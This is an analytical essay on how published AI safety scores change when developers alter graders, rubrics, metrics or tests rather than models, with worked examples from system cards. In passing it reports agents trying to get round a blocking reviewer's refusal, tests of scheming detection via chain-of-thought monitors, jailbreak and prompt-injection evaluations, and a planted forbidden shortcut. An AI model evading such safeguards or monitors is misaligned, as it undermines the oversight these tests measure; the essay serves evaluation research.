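# Designing AI safety metrics that developers cannot quietly improve by changing the measurement

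## What a published safety number is made of

Companies that develop large AI models test each new model for unsafe behaviour before releasing it, and the leading ones publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic usually call the document a system card, and Google calls it a model card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such documents, lists "safety card" and "model report" as other names for much the same thing. A card describes the model, the tests and the scores, often at length. The figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are numbered up to 99.

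The developer writes the card, designs many of the tests, runs most of them and decides what to compare the results with, although outside firms and government institutes do some of the testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that regulators, researchers and companies that build on the model then use the scores as evidence of how it behaves. Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had a list of corrections within two days, and OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test nineteen days after launch because it had misconfigured the original runs.

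When a safety score improves from one card to the next, the model may have become safer, the developer may have measured something different, or both. Readers can't tell which happened without knowing what went into the score.

### The parts of a score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.822 for harassment, where 1 is perfect. The score comes from Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that OpenAI modelled on difficult cases from real use and built around situations its existing models handled badly. The 17.8% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter failures. The card separately gives an experimental estimate that, in ordinary traffic, about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would be marked as potentially violating the harassment policy. This rate is about 300 times lower than the failure rate on the test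 set.

A safety number can depend heavily on the test conditions. These include whether the test runs offline or in the live product (OpenAI ran the harassment test offline), the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, how long it may reason and which outer safeguards are switched on. In simulated office work, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave it written rules on when to ask the user for confirmation, the figure fell to 8.0%.

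A grader, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether each response was acceptable. For Production Benchmarks, the grader is a language model, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two earlier models with downloadable weights. The grader applies a rubric, the written criteria for a pass. This rubric follows OpenAI's own content policy, so revising the policy can change the score even if the model and the conversations stay the same.

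The denominator is what the rate is counted over. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final response in a conversation, but in its simulated mental-health conversations every message from the model counts. The rate also depends on how many attempts make up one case. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two methods of attacking a model's safeguards, in which one method had 392 tries at each harmful request and the other had one. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

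Finally, a score needs something to be compared with. GPT-5.5's score of 0.822 is 3.2 points above the 0.790 of its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking (a point is one hundredth of the scale). It is 1.2 points above GPT-5.2 Thinking's score and 11.6 points above GPT-5.1 Thinking's. Tests of dangerous capabilities often use a fixed threshold instead of an earlier model. For example, OpenAI treats 36.4% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting as one indication of what it calls High biological capability.

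The measurement specification is everything that determines a score apart from the model: the test set, conditions, grader, denominator, and baseline or threshold. McCaslin and colleagues cover similar ground in a longer checklist, which includes how many items a test contains, how many times the developer ran it, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human ones. The item count is easy to overlook. If the harassment set held 500 conversations, the 3.2-point gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, treating the two runs as independent samples. With 5,000 conversations, the margin would be about 1.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gain.

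### Splitting a change in two

Suppose a developer replaces a test between one model and the next. The old model scored 90 on the old test, and the new model scores 95 on the new test. A reader with both cards open sees a gain of five points. Now suppose the old model, run on the new test, scores 94. The five points then divide as follows:

(new model, new test) − (old model, old test)
= [(new model, new test) − (old model, new test)] + [(old model, new test) − (old model, old test)]

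95 − 90 = (95 − 94) + (94 − 90) = 1 + 4

The first bracket is the change due to the model, found by comparing the two models on one test. The second is the change due to measurement, found by comparing one model's results on the two tests, and it accounts for four of the five points. The identity always holds because it only adds and subtracts the same number, and "test" can stand for the whole specification. If the developer changed the grader and the denominator together, the second bracket contains their joint effect, and separating them would take another run.

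Readers usually don't have the 94, the old model's score on the new test. The old card came out before the new test existed, and the developer can publish the new card without that score. To get it, the developer has to do a bridge run, which means running the same model on both versions of the test. This adds work on a superseded model when, as McCaslin and colleagues note, teams are already writing these reports on aggressive commercial schedules.

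Outsiders can rarely produce the number themselves, because they would need the test, which the developer may keep private, and the old model, unchanged. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one described in the safety documents. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that prohibit competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing.

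OpenAI states that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those it published at launch. If an old model has changed since launch, the second bracket includes the effect of that change as well as the effect of changing the test.

The five-point change can also be split another way. Suppose the new model also takes the old test and scores 93. The model then improved by three points on the old test, and moving it to the new test adds the other two. Both splits are correct, but they differ because the two tests respond differently to whatever changed in the model. A developer that reports only one split has chosen which one readers see.

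OpenAI's gpt-oss card happens to contain all four figures, because OpenAI was about to stop publishing an older test of disallowed content and printed it beside Production Benchmarks. These are the scores, out of 100, for requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, with o4-mini as the older model:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99.1 | 65.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 69.2 |

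Comparing o4-mini's score on the old test with gpt-oss-120b's score on the new one shows a drop of 29.9 points, even though gpt-oss-120b, the newer model, did better on both tests. This drop can be split between the change of model and the change of test in two ways. If the models are compared on the new test, the newer model gained 3.4 points and the change of test took away 33.3. If they are compared on the old test, the newer model gained 0.9 points, which brought it to the maximum score, and the change of test took away 30.8. For violent wrongdoing, the choice of split changes the conclusion, because both models scored 100 on the old test but gpt-oss-120b scored 2.8 points below o4-mini on the new one.

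This arithmetic does not establish that the two tests measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial, where nobody would call a treatment superior because its two-year survival rate beat another's three-year rate, however many patients took part. A bridge run between two very different tests still produces a number, but that number may not be a meaningful correction.

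### Why developers change tests, and why their incentives still matter

Many changes to a measurement improve it. OpenAI, for example, dropped its older disallowed-content test because recent models scored so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguished between them.

Test items can also leak into a model's training data. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, scored 81.7% on the original and at most 5.5% on the newer version. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the newer tasks may be harder, but a developer that kept only the original test would have had no way to investigate leakage.

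Some test prompts are wrongly treated as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts about political activities that a published test had labeled harmful. They judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly harmless. OpenAI met a similar problem when GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. It traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. OpenAI still published the score and explained it in a footnote.

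New threats also require new tests. After a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI tested whether its own models would attack the system surrounding a task, which no earlier score could have shown. It gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in that system.

A well-justified change to a measurement can still bias the result, because the developer chooses which flaws to look for and often looks after seeing a disappointing score. In a test of 1,000 responses, 900 of them truly safe, a grader might wrongly fail 20 safe responses and wrongly pass 20 unsafe ones. The errors cancel, so the score is a correct 90%. If the developer then rechecks only the failures and corrects the 20 mistakes there, the score rises to 92%. Each correction is right, but the score is now two points too high because the 20 unsafe responses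 still count as passes.

A harder test of dangerous capabilities can favor the developer, because a low score on such a test is reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues cite ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change is sensible, since a model can guess at multiple choice, but it can also be expected to lower the score and so make the model look less dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues report that companies have tuned models to particular benchmarks of general ability and compared their results with competitors' outdated scores. They warn that similar practices could reach safety testing, but they do not accuse AI developers of rigging safety tests.

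### Disclosed, bridged and quiet changes

The most useful way for a developer to report a change to a test is to disclose it and include a bridge run, which scores the old model on the new version. OpenAI tests whether a coding agent accepts a refusal from Auto-review, a second model that blocks risky commands. In the original test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs. Nineteen days later, OpenAI published results from a slightly updated version, in which the same model tried in 7.3% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, never tried. The improvement is 7.3 points on the updated test, but would be only 5 if measured from the old figure. Some of the 2.3-point rise in the older model's rate may be chance, but readers can see it and allow for it.

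When developers change a scoring rule, they can also publish results under both the old and new rules. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, tended to reward long answers, so OpenAI began adjusting scores for length. The GPT-5.5 system card gives both adjusted and unadjusted scores for five models. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the unadjusted score fell from 64.2 to 58.4, while the adjusted score rose from 50.9 to 56.5. If OpenAI had published only the adjusted scores, readers would have seen an improvement with no sign that it depended on the new rule.

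Disclosing that a measurement has changed is less useful without a bridge run, which scores the older model on the new evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports safety results as small changes, such as −0.33% for responses to images, and warns that they are not directly comparable with results in earlier cards because the evaluations have been improved. OpenAI's Astra card also warns that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare its new results with scores from older cards that are missing from the new table. These warnings help prevent invalid comparisons, but without the older model's score on the new evaluation, readers cannot track safety across several generations of models.

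A developer might replace the grader, remove some items or change the instructions without disclosing it. If the test kept its name, the old and new scores would look like a continuous series. Well-documented cases involving safety tests are lacking, perhaps because developers seldom do this or because outsiders have little means of detecting it.

A quiet change is a change of measurement that readers of the headline number cannot see or cannot correct for. A change that the developer announces is still quiet if readers don't have enough information to work out its effect. The definition does not depend on motive. A developer that fixes a bad test and says so, but skips the bridge run (scoring the same model on both the old and new tests), has made a quiet change in good faith.

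## Changing the grader or the rubric

Researchers can measure the effect of changing the grader directly, by saving a model's responses and grading them more than once.

### The same responses under several graders

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight graders from published studies to identical responses. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding to each request a string of characters that a search program had chosen to defeat the model's refusals. One of the researchers read all 1,040 responses and labeled 48 as successful attacks, or 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's. The eight graders gave rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. Some of the researcher's labels may be wrong, but the spread among the graders doesn't depend on them.

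All eight graders agreed that 918 responses were failed attacks and 10 were successes, so the spread in their results came entirely from the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 labeled successes. Some graders applied different criteria. One counted a response as a success if it contained none of 37 typical refusal phrases. Another, the HarmBench classifier, checks whether the response is an unambiguous case of what the attacker asked for. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two graders flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as parody.

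The choice of grader also affected which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier put attack success at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's Moderation tool, a content filter for software developers, put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the gap under the Moderation tool remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The graders disagreed because the HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama-3 responses to requests for misinformation, and the Moderation tool flagged 32 Llama-3 responses that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons.

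Even with the same grader, changing the cutoff between safe and unsafe can change the measured attack success rate. One of the eight graders was a language model that rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 and above as unsafe gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. For a grader with a scale from 0 to 10, the rate hardly changed with the cutoff because most ratings were at the two ends of the scale.

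*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how changing the grader can change a study's conclusions. The study included 11,622 responses from six models to two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. An early version scored these responses with a program that looked for refusal phrases, although the preregistered plan called for a language model. When Gringras switched to the planned grader, the two sets of verdicts had a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The keyword program had created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The measured rate at which information leaked between the steps of a multi-step system was 39.3% with the keyword program and 4.4% with the language model.

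Two language models agreed much better, with Claude Opus 4.6 giving the same verdict as the main grader in 94.7% of 3,451 comparisons. Replacing one grader with the other would not change the score if the disagreements cancelled out, but would move it by 5.3 points if they all ran in one direction, which is more than many of the gains developers report. In a smaller check weighted towards long responses, GPT-5.2 agreed less well with the main grader on the same two tests (kappa 0.49).

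Disagreement between graders also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language-model graders agreed fairly closely on violence, but on a category that included advice in regulated fields, Anthropic's Haiku diverged from the others by calling most responses unsafe. A developer that swapped graders could therefore see its score change in one category but not another, which would look like a change in the model. Switching to a cheaper grader can also make the model look safer if that grader misses failures. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared five sizes of grader on the same transcripts and, taking the largest grader's verdicts as the reference, found that the two smallest missed too many critical failures for use in deployment decisions.

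Changing a question's format sometimes changes the grader too. Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On questions that encourage a model to agree with the user's opinion, the share of responses that resisted rose from 33.7% in multiple-choice form to 53.3% in open-ended form, and the best-scoring model changed from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones, so the 19.6-point gap combines the effects of format and grader.

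### How grader errors enter the score

Let *a* be the true share of responses that are unsafe. The grader flags some fraction of those, its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some fraction of the safe responses, its false positive rate (FPR). Unsafe responses make up *a* of the total and safe ones make up 1 − *a*, so on average:

measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can receive different scores. In their example, half of attacks truly succeed on each system and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that on the first system the grader catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, giving 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. On the second it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, giving 0.76 ×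 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The scores differ despite equal accuracy because the grader's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second.

A developer can keep exactly the same grader and still change the measurement if the new model writes in a style on which the grader makes different mistakes. The counts that Wan and colleagues report imply that the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 labeled successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for a harmful response, an error they rarely made on other models. When GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor in simulated ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI warned that its process for removing personal details from conversations might be producing false positives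 at different rates for the two models.

False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when true failures are rare. Suppose 1% of responses are truly unsafe, and the grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The measured rate is 0.90% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of it comes from false alarms. If the developer improves the grader so that it wrongly flags only 1% of safe responses, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. If the developer keeps the old grader and halves the model's true failure rate, the measured rate falls only to 2.4%. In this example, improving the grader lowers the measured rate about twice as much as halving the true failure rate does.

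The developer would still be right to repair the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a repair in tests of whether a user can persuade a model to ignore its higher-priority instructions. OpenAI changed the grading to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit. Readers only need to see the old model's score under the repaired grader as well.

### Correcting for known errors

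If the two error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval. For the two equally vulnerable systems in the example, the correction gives the true rate both times, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for one and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the other.

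The correction needs a calibration set of responses that both people and the grader have labeled. Lee and colleagues give an example where the grader accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of incorrect ones and passes 30% of the test overall. About 200 labeled examples are then enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, however large the test is. An interval that wide would still be larger than most of the differences between successive models in a system card, so a developer would need either many more labels or a much better grader. A better grader helps because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when that difference is small. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one.

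Each new model needs some human labels of its own, because reusing an earlier model's calibration assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both. In the same example, applying the first system's error rates to the second gives (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27. The true value is 0.5, so the corrected figure is much less accurate than the raw 0.46.

Finding rare failures takes a lot of labeling. Wan and colleagues' annotator had to read 1,040 responses to find 48 successful attacks. OpenAI has published some of the figures the correction requires for the monitor that looks for misbehaviour by its coding agents. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labeled as serious, the monitor caught 97.6% over repeated runs, and on 63 borderline ones it caught 69%. But it flagged only about 0.01% of the simulated traffic for GPT-5.5 as serious, and a false positive rate of one in ten thousand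 would produce that figure even if there were no misbehaviour. Measuring a rate that low would take tens of thousands of transcripts labeled as harmless. It takes less work for people to read everything the monitor flags, multiply the flagged rate by the share they confirm, and divide by the true positive rate.

Checking graders against one another is no substitute for checking them against human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, for some kinds of harmful behaviour, a panel of graders agreed almost unanimously but consistently disagreed with people. Flagging the same number of responses as a human is also weak evidence that a grader is accurate. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, one of the eight graders flagged 48 responses, as many as the human reader, but the human had not flagged 16 of them.

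The correction also relies on the human labels. It can bring a score into line with what people labeled unsafe, but it cannot show whether the rubric defines "unsafe" correctly.

### The length adjustment in HealthBench

HealthBench, the medical test on which OpenAI adjusts scores for length, awards points for meeting criteria in a rubric. The adjustment leaves answers of 2,000 characters alone, takes points from longer ones and gives points to shorter ones. On the main version of the test the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters:

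adjusted score = unadjusted score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.5 averaged 2,313 characters, so its 58.4 loses 1.9 points and becomes 56.5. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,764 characters, so its 55.6 gains 1.4 points and becomes 57.0. Sol is 2.8 points behind its predecessor before the adjustment and half a point ahead after it. OpenAI prints both sets of scores, here for three versions of the test:

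| | Penalty per 500 characters | GPT-5.5, unadjusted | GPT-5.6 Sol, unadjusted | GPT-5.5, adjusted | GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 57.2 | 64.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 |

OpenAI's reason is that a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so a developer could raise its score by lengthening answers without making them more useful. It adds that needless length burdens patients and clinicians. The argument is good, and OpenAI's own figures support it. GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted HealthBench score of any model in the GPT-5.5 card, and its answers averaged 4,222 characters, nearly twice the length of GPT-5.5's.

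The timing also counts in OpenAI's favour. It published the coefficients with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, eleven weeks before Sol's results, and recomputed older models' scores. The adjustment reduced GPT-5.5's gain over its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.4, on HealthBench Professional from 5.3 points to 3.7. OpenAI kept the same coefficients for GPT-6 Astra in September.

The size of the length penalty is harder to defend than the idea of having one. OpenAI estimated it by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity and fitting a straight line. On the main test, Sol overtakes GPT-5.5 at any penalty above about 2.55 points per 500 characters, so a penalty 15% smaller would have left them level. OpenAI sensibly calls that result flat. It claims an improvement on HealthBench Hard, where Sol also trails before the adjustment and leads after it. That result is less sensitive to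 the size of the penalty, since the break-even point is about 2.5 and the actual penalty is 3.92, but it still depends on accepting the adjustment. HealthBench Professional is the only test where Sol wins both with and without the adjustment.

A linear length penalty also rewards brevity below 2,000 characters, where OpenAI's argument about padding is weaker. *MDIA* (2026), a report on a medical system built from several AI agents, gives some reason to doubt that shorter answers are better in that range. In its 525 test cases from HealthBench Professional, it found that answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47 against 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, because they left out necessary content. Different questions may call for different lengths, so this isn't a clean test of the penalty. The report also shows how a published penalty can become a target, since the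 system's developers knew the coefficient and added instructions to cut wording while keeping doses, time windows and warning signs. OpenAI says it doesn't tell its models about the penalty in their prompts.

Publishing the formula lets outsiders apply it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's medical model, used the same coefficients and reported a score of 59.1 for Sol on HealthBench Professional, close to OpenAI's 60.5. On HealthBench Hard it reported 41.2, eight points above OpenAI's figure. The same adjustment did not make the scores comparable, because the report tested the models with extended reasoning turned off and other parts of the set-up may also have differed.

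### When company policy is the rubric

OpenAI grades its tests of disallowed content against its content policy, so even clarifying how the policy applies can change a score. In a footnote, for example, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's low score for hate to translation requests that its policy allows.

If that is right, the grader produced false positives, and GPT-5.5 was safer than its score suggests. The rule is defensible, since a moderator or a historian may need a faithful translation of a hateful text. But the card gives no corrected score, and the footnote doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 Thinking did better on the same test. The older model may have refused to translate, in which case part of its higher score, 0.943, came from refusing requests that the policy allows. Or it may have translated too, and the grader was inconsistent. Readers would need to know which happened to judge whether anything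 got worse.

In the same table, the extremism score falls from 1.000 to 0.925. This 7.5-point fall is as large as the one for hate, but it has no footnote. OpenAI may have checked that category and found nothing to explain. Still, investigating one score because it is disappointing can introduce the same bias as rechecking only failures. It would be fairer to regrade every model's responses to translation requests under the clarified rule, including those that originally passed, and publish the old and new scores together, as OpenAI does for HealthBench.

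A developer can also change a metric's name and definition. Up to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI called its main measure on Production Benchmarks "not_unsafe" and defined it as the share of cases in which the model produced no output that policy disallows. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls the main measure the "safe completion rate", and it covers the model's actions as well as its responses. The image tests also use the new name, and the simulated mental-health conversations now use a metric called "safe".

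Counting actions can only lower the score on the same conversations or leave it unchanged, because a model that writes an acceptable reply while using a tool to do something forbidden would have passed before and now fails. In conversations without any actions, the change may be only a new label. That label sounds more generous, since "safe completion" suggests that the model completed the task safely, but under the card's definition a refusal can still pass. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately.

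Astra's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is sound on this point, because OpenAI scored both models under the new metric. Comparison with older cards is harder. OpenAI scored Sol under the old metric in July and the new one in September, which comes close to a bridge run. But other parts of the measurement may have changed in between, so readers can't attribute a difference between Sol's two scores to the new definition alone.

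## Retiring, merging and replacing tests

A developer can change what a test's score means by using a new grader or rubric, or remove the test from the results table entirely. Between August 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI retired, merged or replaced at least nine safety tests or parts of tests. It gave a reason each time, and most of the reasons were good, but readers often no longer had the score that would have shown them how much the change mattered.

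### OpenAI's changes, in order

OpenAI first retired the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, an older test. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, described it as relatively saturated, meaning that recent models scored close to the maximum, and said that OpenAI would soon publish only Production Benchmarks, which use multi-turn conversations. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, included only Production Benchmarks. Readers knew little about the replacement. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained of "vanishingly little detail" beyond the names of its categories.

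OpenAI then changed how it reported its jailbreak test. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, and the test, adapted from an academic benchmark called StrongReject, inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. In August 2025 GPT-5's reasoning model scored between 0.995 and 0.999 on the test's four categories. In November OpenAI reported a single overall score, 0.974 for the same model. No average of the four August scores could be that low, so the prompts, the grader or the model must have changed, and OpenAI didn't say which. OpenAI's faster models were also far from saturating the November version. The August release of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.683, and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976.

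Shortly before launching GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, OpenAI replaced this test with a harder one, in which an attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares three models on the new test but gives no final StrongReject scores. In July OpenAI was still revising the new test and described its results, including declines from earlier models, as directional. In the same week of March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced mental-health tests that use simulated conversations that change in response to the model's replies, partly because some earlier tests had saturated.

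In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI also announced that it would drop two of its monitoring tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, until it had better versions. These tests measure whether one model can detect misbehaviour by reading another's written reasoning, its chain of thought. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse than GPT-5 on both. After reading samples of the monitor's errors, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline came from the grading, though it said it could not fully rule out another explanation. In the Memory test, for instance, the model often referred to a supplied hint in its reasoning and the monitor flagged it, but the grader counted the flag as a false alarm because the hint had not visibly changed the final answer. OpenAI had stopped using both tests by the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

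Of all these changes, this one needs the most scrutiny, because both tests had just produced bad results. The diagnosis may well be right, and OpenAI published the bad results along with it. But OpenAI doesn't describe a similar check of the tests on which GPT-5.4 improved, and removing low scores raises an average whatever the reason for removing them. If eleven tests averaged 0.80 and two averaged 0.50, removing the two would raise the overall average from 0.75 to 0.80. OpenAI also updated that part of the GPT-5.4 card on 24 April, the day after it released GPT-5.5, without saying what it had changed, so a reader of the current version can't tell whether the notice came before or after GPT-5.5's results.

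With GPT-5.5, OpenAI also removed two tests that combined text with images, one on illicit behaviour and one on attack planning, saying that its disallowed-content tests already measured those harms. Readers probably lost little, since all five models in the November addendum had scored 1.000 on attack planning and at least 0.980 on illicit behaviour. Those high scores would have been a better reason to remove the tests than duplication. A model might refuse a written request but comply when part of it is in a picture, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its disallowed-content conversations include pictures.

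Eleven days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merged "harassment" into "hate" because the categories overlapped. It also renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test. The new name didn't hide a weak result in July, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 on gore, the lowest score in the model's column, and named gore as the exception to the model's otherwise similar performance.

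The last change came with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI said that recent models had saturated both the Connectors test and the Search and Function-Calling test. The scores it had published eight weeks earlier support this only for Connectors, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. Sol scored 0.910 on Search and Function-Calling, lower than the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. Astra may have saturated that test too, but OpenAI retired it without publishing Astra's score.

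### What the merger did to the table

In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on harassment, its lowest score on Production Benchmarks, and 0.868 on hate. If a developer simply pools two such sets, the merged score is a weighted average:

merged score = *w* × 0.822 + (1 − *w*) × 0.868

Here *w* is harassment's share of the conversations. With equal shares, the merged score is 0.845. If harassment makes up a tenth of the conversations, the merged score is 0.863, and a further ten-point fall in the harassment score would lower it by only one point. Pooling also lets gains and losses offset each other. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the harassment score rose and the hate score fell by more, but a merged score with equal shares would show only a fall of about two points.

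The row that OpenAI published in July doesn't look like a pooled score:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, April card | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 | – |
| Hate, April card | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | – |
| Average of the two, equal weights | 0.757 | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.845 | – |
| "Hate" after the merger, July card | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 |

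For the three oldest models, the July figures match the old hate scores to three decimal places. GPT-5.4's 0.790 on harassment should have lowered its merged score, so OpenAI probably carried the old figures over. But GPT-5.5 rose from 0.868 to 1.000, which is higher than any average of 0.822 and 0.868. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase. It may have regraded the translation requests that its policy allows, tested a later version of the model, or removed many conversations as duplicates. The July table shows an improvement on hate from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while the April table shows a decline. OpenAI's warning about comparisons doesn't address this because it covers only scores outside the table.

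Scores for the Instant models suggest that the hate test changed again after the merger. In May, when the merger was already in effect, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3 Instant 0.904 on hate and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.827. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's card, gives both 1.000. OpenAI had rescored both models in every category, but none of their other scores rose by more than about 0.03. The August hate row contains only three values, 0.965, 0.982 and 1.000, which match two, one and zero failures in a set of 57 conversations. If the merged test is that small, OpenAI may have discarded most of the difficult cases along with the duplicates.

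OpenAI announced the merger, and overlap is a sensible reason for one. It also continued to estimate harassment separately in simulated ordinary traffic, at 8.6 violations per 100,000 conversation turns for Sol. But it had already reported the category inconsistently. The GPT-5.3 Instant card has no harassment row, while the table published for GPT-5.4 two days later does. OpenAI could have used two more lines to report each part of the merged score separately, with its number of conversations.

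### Tests built from earlier models' failures

Building a test around existing models' failures, as OpenAI did with Production Benchmarks, finds hard cases efficiently, but it puts those models at a disadvantage against any later model.

Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, so both score 90. Their weaknesses are unrelated, so B fails only about ten of the prompts that A fails. If the developer makes a new test from A's 100 failures, A scores 0 and B scores about 90, although B is no safer. A test made from B's failures would give the opposite result. The gap depends on how much the failures overlap. B would score 0 on the new test if it failed all the same prompts as A, and 100 if it failed none of them.

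A bridge run makes matters worse here. With A as the old model and B as the new one, the split from the first section becomes:

90 − 90 = (90 − 0) + (0 − 90)

In the bridge run, the model appears to gain 90 points and the new test appears to lower scores by 90, but nothing actually improved. Running B on the old test shows this immediately. If the developer builds the next test from B's failures, model C will appear to beat B by the same margin, and this can continue indefinitely while every model stays equally safe.

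Part of such a gap can come from chance, because models don't always answer the same prompt in the same way. Re-running the old model removes that part. Suppose A always fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts and has a one-in-ten chance of failing each of another 500. It then fails about 100 in any single run, half of them by chance. When the developer re-runs A on the 100 prompts it failed, A fails the 50 it always fails and about five of the others, so it scores about 45 instead of 0. This is regression to the mean, in which results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the second time. B still scores about 90, and the remaining 45-point gap comes from choosing prompts on which A has a lasting weakness.

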